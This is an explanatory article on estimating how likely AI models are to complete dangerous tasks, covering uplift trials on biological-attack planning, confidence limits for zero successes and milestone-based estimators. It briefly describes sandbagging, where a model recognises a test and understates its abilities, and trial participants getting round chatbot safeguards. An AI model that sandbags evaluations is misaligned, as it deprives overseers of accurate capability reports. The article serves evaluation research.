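# Estimating the probability that an AI model completes a dangerous task: uplift trials, elicitation and risk estimates

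## What is being estimated, and why small probabilities are hard to measure

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Government institutes and independent groups also run these tests, which researchers call dangerous-capability evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the results should inform decisions on whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how closely to guard it.

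The evaluator wants to know how likely a system is to complete a particular task. For easy tasks, a handful of trials is enough to find out. For the hardest tasks, the probability may be so small that an evaluator can watch the system fail all day and still learn little about whether it always fails or only nearly always.

### A probability of what?

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model and scaffold together are called an AI agent. The same model can fail a task in one scaffold and complete it in another. The result also depends on the budget, because evaluators cap the time, money or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that an agent may use. An agent that reaches the cap before finishing counts as a failure, even if it would have succeeded with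 twice the budget.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. If the task is to get into a test network, a stolen password might be enough, or the agent might have to bring back a particular file. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate at which a model produces harmful answers changes with the scoring rule, the way of provoking the model, the assumed attacker and the sampling, even when the model stays the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore defines a task's success probability only for one fixed agent configuration and one fixed grader.

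An agent's average score over many tasks doesn't tell an evaluator how likely it is to complete a specific one. An agent that scores 50% on ten tasks might complete each of them half the time, or might always complete five and never the other five.

Often the concern is that a person will use the model as an adviser. The success rate then depends on the person's skill, patience and equipment as much as on the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore defines the quantity to estimate as the success rate of a specified type of attacker, against a specified target, at one step of an attack, with access to a model of a given ability.

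### One run and many runs

The completion probability, p, is the chance that a given system, with given tools and a given budget, finishes a specified task in one run. A run lasts from the start of the task until the agent succeeds or stops. The outcome can vary from run to run, but p stays the same.

A determined user will not stop after one run. The chance of at least one success in n runs is easiest to find by way of the failures. One run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and so at least one succeeds with probability

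1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability of completing the task in a single run, p, is 1/1,000, then 100 independent runs give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, 693 runs give an even chance, and 5,000 runs give more than 99%. A probability that sounds negligible for one run can therefore become near certainty for someone able to repeat the task enough times.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) stresses that evaluators test single tries, while the danger comes from a campaign, meaning many tries at the same task within a fixed budget. The formula counts complete runs and assumes they are independent, which is false if the runs share a hidden cause of success or failure.

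### Uplift, measured three ways

When a person does the work, an evaluator needs to know the success rate both with and without the model, because people can already make some progress with a search engine and a textbook. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with those other resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who have the AI system and a relevant baseline, such as the internet alone.

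Suppose that 45% of the people with internet access complete a task, and 90% of the people who also have the model. There are three common ways to express the difference:

- The risk ratio divides one success rate by the other: 90/45 = 2. (The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad.)
- The percentage-point difference subtracts them: 90 − 45 = 45 points.
- The odds ratio compares odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds are 90/10 = 9 with the model and 45/55 = 0.82 without it, so the ratio is 11.

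"Twice as likely", "45 points more" and "eleven times the odds" can all describe the same trial, one with success rates of 45% and 90%. The odds ratio causes the most trouble because readers tend to interpret it as "eleven times as likely", which *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* expressly rules out. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.2%, the risk ratio is still 2, but the difference is only a tenth of a percentage point. The odds ratio is then almost exactly 2, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when success is rare. *What's the Risk*, a guide for medical researchers, compares these same two pairs of rates to show how a risk ratio on its own can exaggerate a tiny effect or play down a large one.

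In medicine, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both a relative and an absolute measure of effect for any yes-or-no outcome. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of published trials do so. Reporting both is useful because relative measures tend to vary less from one population to another, as *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* notes, but make it easy to overstate an effect when the outcome is rare.

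The risk ratio has two further problems in trials of AI models. If nobody in the internet group succeeds, the ratio involves dividing by zero and comes out infinite, however little the model helps. If 60% of the internet group succeed, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even when everyone with the model succeeds. A low ratio may therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the task was easy.

### Why counting fails

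One way to estimate p is to run the agent many times and count the successes. This works well enough when p is near one half. For example, 50 successes in 100 runs put p between about 40% and 60%. The method is unreliable when p is 1/1,000, because even 1,000 runs will produce only one success on average, and there is a 37% chance that they will produce none. With ten runs, there is a 99% chance that all of them will fail, and an evaluator who sees ten failures can't tell whether p is 1/1,000, 1/10,000 or zero.

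The textbook margin of error is no help either, because for zero successes it comes to zero plus or minus zero. Doctors and engineers have struggled with this for decades, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) follows the problem from emergency medicine to reliability testing. The usual remedy is to ask how large p could be without making the string of failures implausible. If p had some value u, then n runs would all fail with probability (1 − u)^n. Set that equal to 5% and solve for u:

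u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has had a given side effect. It works equally well for an AI agent that has not yet succeeded at a task.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper limit for p |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

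Ten failures in ten runs are thus compatible with an agent that succeeds one time in four. To put p below 1/1,000, an evaluator needs 2,995 runs without a single success, and each run may take hours and be expensive. For more than about 30 runs without a success, the upper limit on p is approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) taught surgeons this "rule of three" when some of them were claiming zero deaths from new keyhole operations. Some AI researchers also report an upper limit when they observe zero events. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an AI evaluation method for false alarms, found 0 in 20, and reported an upper limit of 13.9%, to compare with a tolerance of 20% fixed beforehand.

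Kaur describes the same difficulty in terms of how far a test result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, and 520 test prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public test set) produce no harmful answers. This result is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one, so someone who began at even odds would lower their probability for the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Larger tests have the same problem at lower rates. Even 100,000 independent prompts with no harmful answers cannot halve the odds of a given rate, compared with half that rate, if the given rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. The difficulty is specific to rare events, since 299 trials without a harmful answer are quite informative about a rate of 1 in 100. Evaluators therefore look for alternatives to direct counting, such as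 testing the intermediate stages of a task separately.

### Two kinds of interval

The limits in the table are confidence limits, which people often misread. If evaluators used the procedure for calculating a 95% confidence interval on many systems, the intervals would contain the true value at least 95% of the time. With zero successes in ten runs, the interval is 0 to 26%. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that p lies below 26% for this particular agent.

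A statement of that form needs a credible interval, which requires a prior, a description of how plausible each value of p was before the test. Bayes' rule updates the prior with the results, and the interval covers 95% of the updated probability. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, ten failures in ten runs give an upper limit of 23.8%. This is close to the confidence limit because the uniform prior has the same effect here as one extra failed run.

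This agreement depends on the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other priors with an equal claim to neutrality can bring the upper limit arbitrarily close to zero. It also gives a medical example in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's known rate of 0.15% gives a limit of 0.11%, about sixteen times lower, from the same data. The paper favours such informed priors, which is reasonable for a drug with a close predecessor. An earlier AI model is a less reliable guide to a new one, since evaluators test the new model because it may be much better. A credible limit from a handful of failed runs depends largely on its prior, so readers need to see that prior.

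The same article shows that such a cautious limit can understate the risk when it is used in a further calculation. An author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder, on a test that had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. The cautious upper limit for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the average of the updated distribution gave 5.3%.

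### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues separate a model's capability, what it is able to do, from its propensity, what it is inclined to do. A completion probability normally concerns capability, because the evaluator instructs the agent to do the task and sees whether it succeeds. This is the right thing to measure for misuse, because the human attacker supplies the intention. To estimate the risk that a model will do harm of its own accord, the evaluator also needs to know how often the model would try.

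A model's capability is a poor guide to how it will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and how safely they behaved when they had access to harmful tools. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that models with similar abilities but different levels of traits such as risk aversion performed differently in predictable ways.

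A measured capability score is normally a lower bound. One genuine success proves that the system can do the task, whereas a failure may come from a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, a tight budget or a refusal. A model may also recognise a test and understate its harmful abilities, which is known as sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluations that still work in this case among its priorities. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind uses failed attempts at misuse as evidence of safety, and they concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company's own testers. How far the score falls below the model's true capability therefore depends on how hard evaluators work to bring out its best performance, which the field calls elicitation.

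A test score is normally a lower bound on a model's ability, but it can overstate that ability if the grader is lenient, the model gets lucky in a small sample, or the test questions leaked into the training data. Even when the bound holds, it applies only to the tested task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a strong result on a reasoning test does not establish reliable planning, tool use or execution.

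### From probability to risk

A completion probability becomes a risk only in combination with two other numbers:

risk per year = frequency × probability × harm.

Frequency is how often people (or AI agents) try in a year, probability is the chance that one try succeeds, and harm is the average damage from a success. Bengio and colleagues define risk more briefly, as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Separating frequency from probability makes it clear that a capability test helps estimate only the chance that a try succeeds.

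In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain kind of cyberattack 500 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline risk, which exists without any help from an AI model, is an expected loss of 500 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss becomes $15 million, so the model adds $5 million. This added loss can be calculated from the percentage-point difference (500 × 0.01 × $1 million) or from the baseline and the risk ratio of 1.5 ($10 million × (1.5 − 1)). The odds ratio, about 1.52 here, must first be converted to one of these measures.

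If one attacker launches n runs of an agent at the same target, the probability that the attacker succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An analyst who also includes the n runs in the frequency of attempts counts them twice. The model may also change the other factors in the estimate. For example, people who would never have tried on their own may try with a capable helper, and test runs can't measure how many such people there are.

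## 2023 to early 2024: the first trials of help with attack planning

In the earliest experiment on chatbots and biological weapons, a 2023 classroom exercise, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The organisers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But the exercise had no comparison group working with the internet alone, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine. By the end of January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had each published a trial that included such a group.

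### How an uplift trial works

The design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as biology students if the concern is a beginner with some training. They assign the participants at random to two groups, called arms. The treatment arm gets the model and the internet, and the control arm gets only the internet. If people could choose their arm, the most motivated might pick the model, and any extra skill they had would look like uplift. With random assignment, one arm can be more skilled than the other only by chance, and a large difference becomes less likely as the arms get bigger.

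All participants do the same tasks under the same time limit. In the first trials, they produced only written plans or answers, which experts marked. Ideally the experts don't know which group wrote each one, because a marker who expects the model to help may mark its users' work too generously.

Finally, the researchers compare the average scores. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, a difference counts as significant when p is below 0.05.

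A trial of this kind measures the effect of having access to a model rather than using one, since participants may ignore it. Some people in the treatment arm of OpenAI's trial never used the model. The result is a difference in marks, and converting it into a probability of completing the task requires further assumptions about how well a good written answer predicts success in a laboratory.

### RAND's teams

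*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND trial, in which twelve teams of three researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. RAND wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". RAND did not name the chatbots, which dated from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

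Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest marks, and then scored again. RAND combined the two kinds of mark into one viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility).

This average penalises lopsided plans. Marks of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3.0, while 5 and 1 give only 2.2.

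| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4) | 3.52 | | |
| LLM A (4) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| LLM B (4) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models together (8) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with a model did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. RAND concluded that these models could not help with planning a biological attack.

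The comparison is too small to support so firm a conclusion. Its 36 participants produced only twelve plans. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their trial could detect a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would need a sample ten times larger. The 1.0 figure is generous, because it is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. If a model truly added one point, a trial of this size would miss it about half the time. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, now recommends that evaluators state what effects a trial has the statistical power to detect.

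The absolute marks are better evidence than the difference between them. After seven weeks, no team with a chatbot had written a plan that the specialists considered satisfactory. That finding covers only planning. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that RAND overstated it by speaking of the risk of an attack.

RAND ran three extra teams, all with a chatbot. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the fifteen. No team of similar beginners worked with the internet alone, so these scores don't show whether the model helped beginners. The third extra team was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards and earned the highest score, 5.24, although the team's own account and its chat logs indicate that the model contributed little.

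RAND inferred that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model, and Walsh agrees. The top score only weakly supports this, because that team's plan did not go through the joint scoring session. The session lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and a similar deduction would have put the top team behind the best ordinary team, which scored 5.11. The spread among the ordinary teams with a model, from 1.98 to 5.11, is more persuasive.

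### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 100 individuals, of whom 50 were biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomised within each group and gave 25 experts and 25 students GPT-4 as well as the internet. The rest had the internet alone.

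Each participant did five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. Each task involved a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Participants worked under supervision for up to five hours, and most finished in about three. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and its experts marked the answers blind.

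Each answer received two scores from 1 to 10, one for accuracy (whether it contained the key steps) and one for completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out). Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. GPT-4 did not save time, and its users did not find the tasks easier. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

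Some of the gain in completeness may not be real, because language models write at length, whereas people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. On the accuracy scale, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer. Walsh notes that someone with a single early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule is realistic, since a failed step would stop an attacker, but it hides how close participants came to a correct answer.

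### The dispute over the significance test

OpenAI made 50 comparisons between the two arms, one for each of five measures on each of five tasks in each of two groups of participants. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, in this case lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI noted in a footnote that total accuracy would have been significant if tested on its own and without the correction.

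Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, criticized this analysis in February 2024. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who test many hunches and report whichever one succeeds. In his view, OpenAI needed only one test because it had one obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and the unnecessary correction made a real effect look like nothing. He added that a sample of 25 per arm could not show that there was no effect.

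Two further arguments in the same critique are weaker. On each of the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 reached a high score more often, and Marcus compares this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results are not independent as coin tosses are, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the experts given GPT-4 happened to be more able, they would tend to lead on all five.

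Marcus also points to a single task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it, a risk ratio of 4. But if those five successes had been distributed at random among the 50 experts, the GPT-4 group would have had four or more of them about 17% of the time.

OpenAI's report contains the closest thing to a reply. Besides the footnote, it warns that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, whereas a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. This concedes much of Marcus's case. Marcus is right on the central question, because a correction that gives the difficulty ratings the same weight as accuracy is a poor way to look for danger. But choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would also be unsafe, and the report does not name a main measure. Marcus proposes a larger group of experts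 and a single test registered in advance, which would deal with both problems.

A confidence interval, which shows how large the effect could still be, would also have served readers better than a verdict of "not significant".

### Refusals

Chatbots refuse many questions about biological weapons, and this affected both trials. RAND's chat logs showed that LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web. LLM B gave more information, but its users lost time on repeated attempts and on checking its answers. RAND's null result could therefore mean that the models lacked the knowledge to help, or that they had it but their safeguards kept the teams from getting it.

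OpenAI avoided the problem for its experts by giving them a research version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing. For security reasons, the students got the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', though a second count, with GPT-4 as the judge, found a smaller gap. It is therefore unclear whether the experts gained more because they knew what to ask or because their version refused less often.

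In a later trial, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI separated the two explanations by randomly assigning both experts and novices to one of three arms: the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o without refusals. The gap between the two GPT-4o arms measures how much the refusals hold people back, which an evaluator needs to know to judge the product as sold. The gap between the unrestricted version and the internet measures how much the model could help if its safeguards failed or were removed.

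Safeguards can also change during a trial. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. One had seen a model start refusing more often after an unannounced update. Participants who start in different weeks may therefore be using effectively different models.

### How much uplift would be dangerous?

Even if the gain of 0.88 points was real, OpenAI could not say whether it mattered, because nobody had established how much extra access to information it would take to make an attack more likely. For a rough answer, it counted the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10. More experts reached that score with GPT-4, but again the difference was not statistically significant. Marcus calls the cut-off arbitrary and notes that real attackers could work in groups, for longer, and by trial and error.

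Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) later fixed a threshold before collecting any data. Their paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, requires a difference to be statistically significant and larger than 10% of the scale. The experts' gain in accuracy in OpenAI's trial was just under 10%, so it would miss the second condition. Setting a threshold in advance stops evaluators from moving it to suit the results, but they still have to work out how a gain of 10% of the scale relates to the chance of a real attack.

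*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis tests and describe in detail how people's behaviour changes when they have a model, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This is sensible advice for a trial with ten or twenty participants. It suits OpenAI's purpose less well, because the company wanted a tripwire, which has to give a yes-or-no answer about whether a model calls for more caution.

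### What has changed since, and what hasn't

Both trials tested models from 2023, and OpenAI ran GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools. Current models are far more capable, so neither result is evidence about them. RAND's later paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about newer models, arguing that three from 2024 do raise the risk. That paper relies on conversations with the models and historical cases, so it doesn't provide a better comparison than the earlier trial.

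The two null results are also less independent than they seem. Peppin and colleagues list Gryphon Scientific as a participant in three of the four early studies they review, including both of these, and two of RAND's eight graders were affiliated with the firm. If its specialists were wrong about what makes a plan workable, the error could have affected both trials.

Other difficulties have grown. In 2023 OpenAI could tell its control arm not to use any AI, and it had someone watch the experts' screens. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects more cheating in trials of language models than in drug trials, where a control participant probably can't get the drug. Anyone can open a chatbot at home. Participants also know which arm they are in, and their expectations of the model may change how hard they try. The control condition, "the internet alone", is also harder to define now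 that AI is part of so many everyday tools, and fewer and fewer people use the internet without it.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. Neither RAND nor OpenAI included one, so neither could tell whether people improved the model's work, merely passed it on, or made it worse.

Finally, a trial with people is hard to repeat when a new model comes out. The researchers have to recruit and pay new participants, who by then will have had more practice with chatbots than the last group, so any change in uplift will reflect both the model's progress and the users'.

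## 2024: estimating the success rate of a task that no run completes

Few evaluators can carry out the thousands of failed runs it would take to rule out a small probability of success. In March 2024, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced two ways to estimate the success rate on tasks that an agent hardly ever completes. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on self-proliferation tasks, in which an AI agent must do things like acquire resources or set up its own infrastructure. The milestone method tests the stages of a task separately and multiplies the success rates. Expert best-of-N measures how much help the agent needs from a human.

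### Multiplying the stages

The milestone method divides a task into intermediate stages, called milestones, which the agent must pass in a fixed order. Evaluators put the agent at the start of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and count how often it passes. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

p = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 1 and 2) × …

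Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent gets ten attempts at each. It passes the first milestone eight times, the second five times, the third three times and the fourth twice. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Ten runs of the whole task would probably have produced no successes, because an agent with a success rate of 2.4% has a 78% chance of failing all ten. On average, eight of the ten would pass the first milestone, four the second and 1.2 the third, so the evaluator would see about one attempt at the hard final stage, compared with ten under the milestone method.

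Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, a team of independent researchers and staff of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other risks, examined both of DeepMind's estimators in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). They show that, if the success rate for the whole task equals the product of the success rates for its stages, the milestone estimate never has a larger variance (a measure of random error) than the success rate in the same number of complete runs. In the example above, the milestone estimate reduces the typical error from 4.8 percentage points to 2.3.

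The advantage is greater on harder tasks. If an agent passes each of four milestones one time in ten, it completes the task once in 10,000 runs. A hundred complete runs would have a 99% chance of producing no successes, while a hundred attempts per milestone would usually give an estimate within a factor of two of the true rate. The two methods need similar resources because each milestone attempt covers only part of the task, although someone has to prepare the starting points.

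### Forty failures and a bound of 1 in 2,700

If the agent fails every attempt at even one milestone, the product is zero, which is no more believable than an estimate of zero from ten failed complete runs. Phuong and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian version, which gives each milestone's success rate a uniform prior. After s successes in n attempts, the average of the updated distribution is (s + 1)/(n + 2). In the example, the four averages are 9/12, 6/12, 4/12 and 3/12, and their product is 3.1% instead of 2.4%. To find an upper bound for the whole task, one can draw a rate for each milestone from its updated distribution, multiply the four rates, and repeat this many times. The bound is the value that 97.5% of the products fall below.

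One of DeepMind's tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues recount that both Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every milestone, and that the reported upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. An evaluator who tested only complete runs would need about 10,000 failures in a row to reach that bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues later used the same forty failures to bound the risk from a whole campaign.

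Nearly all of this extra strength comes from assuming that the agent has to pass four separate milestones, and the forty failures are no evidence that it does. Ten failures at a single milestone give an upper limit of 28%. Multiplying four such limits gives about 1 in 150, and the Bayesian bound is lower still because all four rates are unlikely to be near their limits at once.

The uniform priors also push the estimate for the whole task downward. Before the agent has made any attempts, they imply an upper limit of 34% for a task with four milestones and 3% for one with eight. An evaluator could therefore lower the reported upper limit by dividing the same task into more milestones.

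### Counting an expert's help

Expert best-of-N is for tasks where the agent gets stuck even with milestones. Each time the agent acts, the software samples N possible continuations from the model and ranks them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would move the task forward, and the agent continues from there. The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the agent receives.

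The method measures this help in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so b bits correspond to a probability of 1/2^b. Choosing the continuation at rank i costs

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits,

which corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). Rank 1 costs 1 bit (a probability of 1/2), rank 2 costs 2.6 bits (1/6) and rank 10 costs 6.8 bits (1/110). The estimate for the task is the product of these probabilities over all steps. If the expert picks ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3 in a task with five steps, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/576, or 0.17%.

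The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they can serve as a probability distribution over ranks, and they shrink more slowly than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. But they are the same for every agent and every task, which causes a serious error. For example, if an agent would always complete a certain ten-step task without help, the expert approves its first continuation every time, and the estimate is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

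Højmark and colleagues show that a better conversion from bits to probabilities can't fix this. Adding a trivial final step to a task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough trivial steps, an easy task takes as many bits as a hard one, so any formula that converts the number of bits to a probability must give both tasks the same success rate.

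### Ten tasks with measurable success rates

To test the two estimators, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that an agent completes often enough that they could measure its success rate by counting successes. They used ten, several adapted from GAIA, a public set of test questions for AI assistants. In one, the agent had to follow a trail of puzzles through a series of folders, and in another it had to work out how long a marathon champion would take to run to the Moon. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Each task had between two and eight milestones. The team chose tasks in which each stage builds on the one before, which should favour the milestone method.

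For each task, the team did 100 complete runs and 100 attempts at each milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone, picked at random. The team graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

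| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of estimate | Measured, strict | Measured, outcome only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon to the Moon | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
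| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone method did well under strict grading. The measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one task, the script, where a single run in 100 succeeded. If the true rate were 0.3%, the interval's upper limit, 100 runs would still produce at least one success about a quarter of the time.

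Under outcome grading, the measured rate was above the upper limit on seven of the ten tasks. On two of these, the marathon and Collatz tasks, the excess was less than two percentage points, which is within the typical error of about four points for a rate measured in 100 runs. The excess was larger on the scavenger hunt and the freon task, which the agent completed 79% and 91% of the time, against estimates of 39% and 56%. The relative error was largest on the script task, the only one where success was rare. The estimate was 0.1%, and the agent succeeded in three of 100 runs.

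Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, and it gave the hardest of the ten tasks a higher estimate than the easiest. In the easiest, the doubling task, the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on through eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight first choices in a row would give. The estimate for the hardest, the script task, was 0.8%. These figures average only three expert-guided runs per task. They also leave out runs that failed despite the expert's help, which should have made the estimates too high.

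The good results under strict grading are mostly for success rates between 20% and 96%. They don't show that the method works at 1 in 2,700, where small errors in the estimate for each stage multiply and nobody can count successes to check the result.

### Other routes to the goal

An agent can reach the final result by passing every milestone in order or in some other way, and its true success rate is the sum of the two probabilities. The milestone method estimates only the first. It looked so good under strict grading because that grading sets the second to zero. In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 79 successful runs had missed at least one milestone or passed them out of order.

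Agents leave the prescribed path for ordinary reasons. They may do the stages in a different order, or guess an intermediate answer and carry on. In one calculation the model worked in marathons per hour, while the milestone was in kilometres per hour. Sometimes an agent completes a stage but doesn't submit the result. This omission makes the estimate too low, but it isn't a new route to the goal, so the gap between the two measured columns somewhat exaggerates how inventive the agents were.

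This underestimate makes a model look safer than it is, which is the wrong way to err in a test of dangerous capabilities. The problem is likely to grow as models improve, because a more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle. The milestone method works best for tasks whose steps must happen in a fixed order. For example, nobody can generate an address for a digital wallet before creating the wallet. In a large software project, however, an agent can usually start in several places. Højmark and colleagues expect predefined milestones to cover less of what a successful agent might do as tasks become more complex.

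Newer agents show a similar gap between finishing a task and passing every stage of it. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents on software features built in several stages. Of 273 runs that passed the check on the last stage, 69 failed a check on the whole chain of stages. A software company would rightly call those 69 runs failures, but if the task were harmful, an evaluator should usually count them as successes, because skipping a stage doesn't make the result less harmful.

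### Do the stages really multiply?

Even if there is only one route, multiplying the stages' success rates gives the right answer only if an agent placed at the start of a stage does as well as one that got there by itself. Suppose an agent picks a sound plan in half of its runs and passes both stages of a task, and in the other half picks a hopeless plan and fails both. It completes the task 50% of the time. If evaluators test each stage from a prepared state that leaves the choice of plan open, the agent passes each stage half the time, and the product is 25%.

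Something like this happens in practice. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks, carried out by sending requests to simulated web services, and on each task separately. Multiplying the separate success rates predicts that the models will complete 41.4% of the 20-task chains, but they completed 74.4%. The observed rate leaves out two groups of tasks with chains that no model completed; including them lowers it to 60.9%. Wan and colleagues suggest that the chains do better than predicted partly because models that manage the early parts of a chain tend to manage the later ones, and partly because the grader skips some of the intermediate checks. The second cause is the problem of outcome grading again.

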